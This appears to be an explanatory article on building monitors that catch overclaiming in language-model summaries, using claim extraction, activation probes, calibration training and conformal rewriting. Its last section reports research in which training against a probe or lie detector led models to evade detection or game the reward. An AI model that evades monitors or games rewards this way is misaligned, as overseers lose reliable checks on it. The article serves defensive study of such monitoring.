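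This score doesn't measure how much evidence a claim has. It is also zero for any text without performed hesitancy, even one that insists throughout that its conclusions are "without question" true, which is the most obvious form of overclaiming. The prompt asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could have encouraged some of the empty hedging, although Bakhshi argues that the prompt reduced it. The study also didn't systematically check the language model's annotations against human ones. Its results are therefore better evidence about style than about overclaiming, but they show why a monitor can't just count hedges.

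### A monitor, step by step

A monitor first has to isolate individual claims, because a long answer can contain dozens. Answers in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) contained about 64 on average. The paper used probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. One probe uses the activations at each token to mark where a factual claim begins and ends. Another uses the activations across the claim to estimate the probability that it is false. A larger model provided the training labels by checking the claims with web searches.

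The next step is to record each claim's strength and scope. For example, if a study found that a drug "may have reduced pain in some of the 40 patients" and the summary is "the drug reduces pain", the records would look like this:

| Property | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| Modality | "may have" | None |
| Quantifier | "some" | None |
| Population | The 40 patients | Patients in general |
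| Time | Past | Present |

The monitor then estimates the support for the claim. It can use repeated samples or a probe to check the claim against the model's own confidence. Checking the claim against the source requires finding where the source makes the same claim, which may be in several places. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion.

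*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models removing hedges as they help people write, but doesn't prove it. A summary that matches an abstract exactly can therefore still overclaim relative to the full paper, so a monitor should compare the summary with the full text where possible.

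Finally, the monitor flags the differences that matter. It can compare strength by subtracting *e* from *d*, but its rule for scope has to take the quantifier into account, since dropping "over 65" from "all patients over 65" is an overclaim, while dropping it from "some patients over 65" is not. The monitor should always flag a change of polarity.

Prasad and colleagues' probes cover the first step and part of the third, since they estimate whether a claim is false. No published monitor appears to use activations to compare a summary's hedges and scope with those of its source.

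### What activations add to reading the text

The source and the summary are both text, so a classifier can compare them without access to the model that wrote the summary. Activations are more useful for checking whether a claim exceeds the model's own confidence, because an unhedged answer doesn't show how often the model would have answered differently.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to predict whether Qwen3-14B, which reasons in text before answering, will answer correctly. One is a linear probe on the activations just before the answer. The other is a classifier that uses the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations in it, the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities. Both learned from the same set of trivia questions. On three other sets of factual questions, the average expected calibration error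 was about 0.06 for the probe and 0.33 for the classifier.

The probe was clearly better, but four summary features are a weak substitute for reading the text. A fairer test would compare the probe with a language model trained on the full reasoning and answer. More complex probes may not help much, since *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes consistently did best at a similar task.

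Activations don't reveal every error. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer each time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67, so it failed to detect confident misconceptions. On the factual questions, the probe mostly separated questions the model knew from ones it didn't, but its AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers to the same question was only 0.65. Such a probe is better at flagging risky topics than at identifying which claim about a topic is wrong.

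Prasad and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among a model's corrections. For each false claim, they sampled up to 256 attempts by Gemma to retract or correct it, then picked the best one using either probes on its activations or scores from 1 to 10 that Gemma wrote itself. With 256 attempts, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. But the probes had learned from the larger model's labels and Gemma's scoring had not, so the gap doesn't show that the written judgement lacks the information.

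Prasad and colleagues used the probes to score Gemma's corrections during training, at a cost of about $3,800 for the first 300 steps. They estimate that using the larger model and web searches instead would have cost about $344,000.

Negation is difficult for both text classifiers and truth probes. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) rewrote existing hallucination-detection tests to use negated wording. Models struggled to detect the hallucinations and often gave logically inconsistent judgements. Truth probes can also give reversed answers on negated statements, so replacing a text classifier with a probe wouldn't necessarily help.

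When a summary claims more than its source, comparing the two texts is enough to find the error. If the summary dropped a "may" that was in the source, activations could help developers work out whether the model lost it while reading the source or while writing the summary.

### Why most flags could be false alarms

A monitor can catch most overclaims even if most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 5% of claims are overclaims, and the monitor flags 80% of them but also 10% of the sound claims. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 40 of the 50 overclaims and 95 of the 950 sound claims, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

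In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are overclaims, *s* the share of overclaims caught and *f* the share of sound claims flagged, then

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of flags that are correct from 30% to 81%. Catching every overclaim, with the false alarm rate still at 10%, would raise it only to 34%. For an answer with 64 claims, the original monitor would raise about nine flags, of which two or three would be correct. A reader who checked all the flags might soon start ignoring new ones.

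The assumed rate of 5% per claim is compatible with a much higher rate per summary. If summaries make ten claims each, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being an overclaim, about 40% of summaries contain at least one. Peters and Chin-Yee report rates for whole summaries, so their rates can't be used as values of *p*.

Published precision figures also depend on how common false claims are in the test. In its final evaluation, the monitor from Prasad and colleagues caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of its flags were correct. If 30% of the claims in that test were false, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 4% of the true ones. At those rates, only 41% of its flags would be correct on text where 5% of claims are false.

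### What each correction changes

Developers can respond to a flag by changing the wording, the model's reported confidence or the claim itself. These examples show how each method might apply to "the drug reduces pain".

| Correction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Steering towards doubt | The drug might reduce pain. |
| Fine-tuning stated confidence | The drug reduces pain (confidence: 60%). |
| Rewriting the claim to be less specific | The drug affects some symptoms. |
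| Restoring the source's qualifiers | The drug may have reduced pain in some of the 40 patients. |

Steering along the verbal uncertainty direction, or boosting the features behind "might", can add a hedge but can't restore a missing detail about which patients the claim covers. Either method is also likely to add unnecessary hedges unless something controls its strength. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether a confident answer is wrong. The probes read activations at the tokens between the answer and the model's statement of whether it is confident, and the estimate guides an intervention in later layers. Intervening in earlier layers could make the estimate unreliable by changing the activations the probes read.

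Fine-tuning can teach a model to report a probe's estimate by itself, without the extra pass that adaptive confidence steering needs. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' average stated confidence was between 95% and 99%, although probes on their activations could usually separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Cacioli used each model's probe scores as confidence targets for low-rank adaptation.

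In models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right from wrong answers. Values above 100% mean stated confidence did better than the probe. At 70 billion parameters, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap, measured using the probabilities the model assigned to the confidence tokens, not the number it wrote.

Xi and colleagues took a similar approach with samples of a model's own reasoning. In one sample, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe scored that answer at 0.665, so they replaced 85 with 66 and left the rest of the text unchanged. Training on 10,000 such samples reduced the average calibration error on the three unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the same samples with the original numbers left the error at 0.522.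 Accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so the new numbers changed the model's confidence and not its answers.

Training on the share of a model's samples that are right gave a higher error of 0.227, even though that share is a more direct estimate of the model's accuracy. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations already encode but can only memorise anything else. The choice of training questions also matters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt with Gemma 3 4B that failed because the planned training set left out every question whose most common answer was wrong, which made the confidence targets too similar to learn from. The later attempt restored 893 of these questions.

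These methods train numeric scores, and it isn't clear that hedges would change with them. Xi and colleagues kept only samples whose wording already fit the new score, so the training didn't directly teach the model to rewrite overconfident sentences.

### Rewriting a claim until the model can support it

A less specific answer can be true when a precise one is likely to be false. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) uses this idea to rewrite claims. The method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen number of samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits the whole set.

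Suppose a model is asked 100 times for the largest US city and answers Los Angeles 45 times, New York 25 times, Chicago 20 times and other cities 10 times. If the final answer has to cover at least 40 samples, it is "Los Angeles". If it has to cover 70, it must also include New York and could become "a coastal city". If it has to cover 90, it must include Chicago too and could become "one of the three most populous cities". If "largest" refers to population, the first answer is wrong and the other two are right.

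The method chooses the threshold using questions with known answers. A statistical test finds settings that, with high probability, keep the error rate below a chosen limit. This calibration is necessary because the rewrites don't always match their intended sets of answers. In a check of 53 examples, a human annotator judged which answers each rewrite allowed. Of the answers the annotator chose, 81% were in the intended set, and the annotator chose 91% of the answers in that set.

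An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that gave less specific answers outperformed GPT-4o in factual accuracy on SimpleQA. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, which accepted any relevant answer consistent with the reference, however vague. On a separate measure, the answers became steadily less informative as the threshold rose. The method still compares well with refusing to answer, because it gives the user some information on every question. It was also considerably more accurate on SimpleQA than a system that declined to answer when its confidence was low.

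Sampling and rewriting take a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 3,800 of the rewrites. When they told the fine-tuned model how certain a claim should be, it adjusted claims from biographies more consistently than the original model did.

The rewriter uses the model's sampled answers, so it addresses claims that exceed the model's confidence. If all the samples agree that a drug works, they give the rewriter no basis for restoring a study's "may". Making a claim less specific also doesn't necessarily narrow its scope. "The drug affects some symptoms" is vaguer than "the drug reduces pain", but it could still apply to every patient. For a summary, it would be better to copy the missing qualifiers from the source, since a text comparison has already identified them.

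### Over-hedging and lost information

In the base-rate example, adding a hedge to every flagged claim would soften 40 overclaims and weaken 95 sound claims. Steering similarly removed some correct answers. A developer could reduce this harm by sending flagged claims to a slower check and changing only those that fail it.

Corrections can be selective. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to retract or correct claims that their probes flagged, and the number of claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 63.4. When they inserted the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, the number fell to 59.1. They report that the full system reduced false claims by 58%. More than half of that reduction came from how the inserted corrections affected the rest of the answer, perhaps by making the model more cautious.

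The system directly resolved only about a third of the false claims. The monitor caught 56% of them, and the model properly fixed or retracted 58% of those.

Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that AI literature tools should report how much information they removed and whether a reader can recover it. For a shortened claim, a tool could link to the sentence that gives the sample and the conditions. This would keep the summary brief without hiding the study's limits, although readers who didn't follow the link could still be misled.

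### Training against a probe

If training rewards a model for avoiding a probe's flags, the model can become more honest or learn to avoid detection. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that penalising a small model whenever a probe detected unwanted behaviour could make the probe unreliable. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector could produce either honest or evasive models, depending on the training method and the detector's accuracy.

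Prasad and colleagues also used probes to reward a model, but they ran the probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. The probes that scored the corrections worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so the training doesn't seem to have made them less effective. Prasad and colleagues caution that longer training might change this.

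The confidence training that Cacioli and Xi and colleagues used carries less of this risk, because it rewards the model for repeating a fixed score, not for lowering it. It still changes the weights, so the original probe may need recalibrating before it can monitor the new model. Developers could also keep a separate check out of training. For summaries, a comparison with the source text would work well, because changes in the model's activations can't alter the source.
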